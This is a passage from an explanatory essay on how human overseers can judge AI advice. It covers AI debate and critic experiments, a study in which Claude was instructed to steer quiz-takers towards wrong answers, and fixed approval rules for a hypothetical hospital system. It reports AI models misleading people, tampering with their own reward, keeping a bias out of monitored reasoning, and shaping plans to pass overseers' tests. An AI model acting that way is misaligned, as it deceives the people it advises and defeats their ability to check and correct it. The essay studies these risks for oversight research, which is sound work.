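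The critic helped in three pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Blanket scepticism would also have made them reject more correct solutions, so this is good evidence of discounting, although it comes only from AI judges and problems with answers a computer could check.

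In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't establish which of these problems mattered more. They found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further rounds added nothing measurable.

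### What an opponent supplies, and when it fails

Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong and found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. She would have had to ask for a passage she didn't know existed. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that passage to her.

If the hospital's system shows the overseer only its six best test results out of twenty, a second system with access to the test records can show her the other fourteen, so she doesn't have to rely on the first system's disclosure of its technique. Milgrom and Roberts described this benefit of competition.

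This depends on the opponent being able to prove its claims. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which it was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The advisers in Carro's experiments had no source text to quote, which may be one reason debate helped those judges less.

An opponent may also miss the same things as the system it is criticising. Carro's debaters were two copies of one model. If the hospital's system mistakes a faulty backup for a working one, a copy of it will probably make the same mistake. Even an opponent that detects the problem may be unable to explain it to an overseer who lacks the background. Michael and colleagues expect some questions to produce arguments too complicated for a judge to follow, and hope that the judge would then at least stay unsure.

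Adding an opponent also does little to constrain a persuader that understands the judge. If two systems know that the overseer finds precedents reassuring, both can cite them, and the one that tells the better story may win. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which AI debaters, trained to win in front of a weaker AI judge, learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

An opponent who must always disagree will sometimes talk the judge out of a correct answer. When the main debater in Kenton's experiments had chosen correctly, judges did slightly worse with an opponent than without one. If nearly all of the hospital system's plans are safe, a critic that must attack every one could do more harm than good. Elasky's critic was able to agree, which avoids some of this harm.

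### An AI that helped and misled quiz-takers

Most people who use an AI hear no one argue against it and have only a vague idea that it may be wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation with 888 people. Each answered ten questions, choosing between two answers and earning more for correct ones. Most of them chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz-taker towards the right answer or the wrong one.

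The researchers told the quiz-takers that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful", but not that the partner was instructed to mislead them on about half the questions. The researchers also forbade them to search the web.

| Quiz-taker's partner | Correct when steered right | Correct when steered wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
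| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | 68.8% |

People's accuracy did not improve on balance with human partners and fell slightly with Claude. Claude helped more than the human partners when it told the truth, but also did more harm when it didn't. On these figures, listening to Claude would have improved people's accuracy only if it steered them correctly on more than 55% of questions. In a follow-up with a different mix of questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when it wasn't, so it would have had to be truthful more than about 68% of the time for people to benefit.

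Some of the original questions asked for forecasts, so nobody knew their answers yet. Excluding these questions increased Claude's effects to about 14 points up and 19 points down.

People seem to have learned to discount Claude's advice. Over the ten questions, Claude's success at pushing wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers barely changed. People who had confidently resisted one of its false claims also followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. But these percentages cover good advice as well as bad, and the people who resisted may have known more to begin with.

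Knowing more seems to protect people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false answers if listeners had low confidence. They were relatively less persuasive for false answers only when listeners were already sure of the truth. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so being sure is a poor guide to when they should resist an AI's argument.

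The quiz results look very different from Khan's, where human judges improved from 60% to 78% by questioning an adviser that was wrong just as often. Khan's judges had trained for the task and knew nothing about the stories beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. But they could also rely on quotations the software had verified. The quiz-takers had only their partner's word, as did the people Carro's consultants failed to help. A warning that an adviser may be dishonest seems much more useful to a listener who can check some of what the adviser says.

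### What an AI's stake is

A fuller disclosure to the quiz-takers would have told them what their partner stood to gain. For the human persuaders, that was money. Claude earned nothing, yet it misled people more effectively, because its instructions told it to. To disclose an AI's stake, someone first has to decide what counts as one. At least four different things could push the hospital's system towards approval, and different people know about each of them:

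| What might push the system towards approval | Who could truthfully disclose it | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier earns a fee when the records move | The supplier | Read the contracts and accounts |
| The system's instructions tell it to win approval | Whoever wrote the instructions | Have an auditor compare them with the system's logs |
| Training rewarded it for approvals | The developer, in part | Inspect the scoring rule and re-mark a sample of the answers it rewarded |
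| It has acquired an aim of its own, such as finishing tasks without interruption | Possibly nobody | Test its behaviour, examine its internals, read its reasoning |

The supplier's interest is the easiest thing to verify in a disclosure, but the least informative. A system might be honest even when its supplier has a large fee at stake, or exaggerate by accident when there is no fee.

Instructions affect what the system says more directly, and the campaign card disclosed them. In Liu's experiment, Claude misled people once the researchers asked it to, even though Anthropic promotes it as a safe and honest model. The hospital could also measure the effect of an instruction by removing it and comparing the system's two accounts of the same plan. Even if nothing in the instructions tells the system to oversell, its training may have made it tend to do so.

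A developer can publish the rule it used to score answers in training and still not know what the rule rewarded in practice. Michael and colleagues explain that if the people rating a model's answers can't tell true ones from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful. The developer of the hospital's system could honestly report that it had rewarded accurate safety assessments when it had rewarded assessments that tired raters found convincing. To find out which it had rewarded, experts would have to recheck some of those assessments with more time or better information than the original raters had.

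The system may also have learned an aim that nobody wrote down or meant to reward. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that had learned simple ways of exploiting their training, such as flattery, went on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward. A system may be unable to describe such an aim accurately, and if the aim is to win approval, it has a reason to deny having it. The hospital also can't switch the aim off to test its effect, as it could with an instruction.

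A judge might be able to check an adviser by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In Khan's and Kenton's experiments, the advisers wrote private notes before each argument, which the judges never saw. A judge who could read a consultant's notes would often have learned immediately which side the consultant was on. But this check works only if the notes reflect what drives the answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less reliable. If developers train a system not to write notes that reveal a bias, it may learn to leave the bias out of the notes and keep it in the advice.

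None of these four disclosures gives the overseer the single number that the theory of known bias assumes she has. She would still have to find out how far the system had slanted its account of the plan she is judging.

### Rules fixed in advance

The overseer could decide beforehand what would make her approve a plan, then stick to those criteria whatever the system says. Perhaps she then wouldn't need to discount anything.

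Her rule for approving a plan has to depend on something the system can't change by talking to her, such as the results of tests that the hospital chooses and runs itself. A rule based on her own confidence would not be enough. If she resolves to approve any plan she rates above 60%, the conversation can still raise her rating from 40% to 70%.

Suppose 40 of every 100 plans are safe and, as before, each test passes with probability 0.7 if the plan is safe and 0.4 if it is not. The overseer ignores everything the system tells her and requires enough passes that a plan meeting the requirement is more than 60% likely to be safe.

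| Tests per plan | Passes required | Safe plans she rejects, out of 40 | Unsafe plans she approves, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

She no longer has to estimate how far the system has shifted her judgment, but she has to either reject some safe plans or run more tests. With ten tests, she rejects more than a third of the safe plans. The system might correctly report that two of the failed tests were faulty, but her rule would still prevent her from acting on that.

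How much the overseer loses by ignoring advice depends on how useful it is. Liu's quiz-takers would have lost nothing on average by ignoring their partners. Khan's human judges would have lost 18 points by ignoring a consultant, even though it defended the wrong answer half the time. The best arrangement in Kenton's experiments was letting the judge read the article. For the overseer, this would mean examining the servers herself, but hospitals will want AI systems partly because their staff lack the time or skill to do that.

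A less drastic rule would let the overseer listen but act only when she is very sure. When Khan's team discarded the debate judgments that human judges had made with less than 75% confidence, the remaining ones were 94% accurate, but 35% of the questions were left undecided. The rule worked because the judges' confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy, but Michael's judges were overconfident after consultancies. A system that can make the overseer feel certain could get her to approve any plan under this rule.

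Researchers are also developing rules with formal guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making AI systems act cautiously with conformal techniques, which typically use past cases to set a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Such guarantees often assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and an AI system that adapts to the rule can break that assumption.

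The overseer's tests have the same weakness. The system can't change a test result by arguing, but it writes the plans, and over time it may learn which features help a plan pass. Suppose this raises an unsafe plan's chance of passing each test from 0.4 to 0.6 without making the plan any safer. Under the ten-test rule, the overseer would then approve 23 of 60 unsafe plans instead of 3. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep changing its tests and hide the results from the system, which would also stop the system from learning how to fix the plans that failed.
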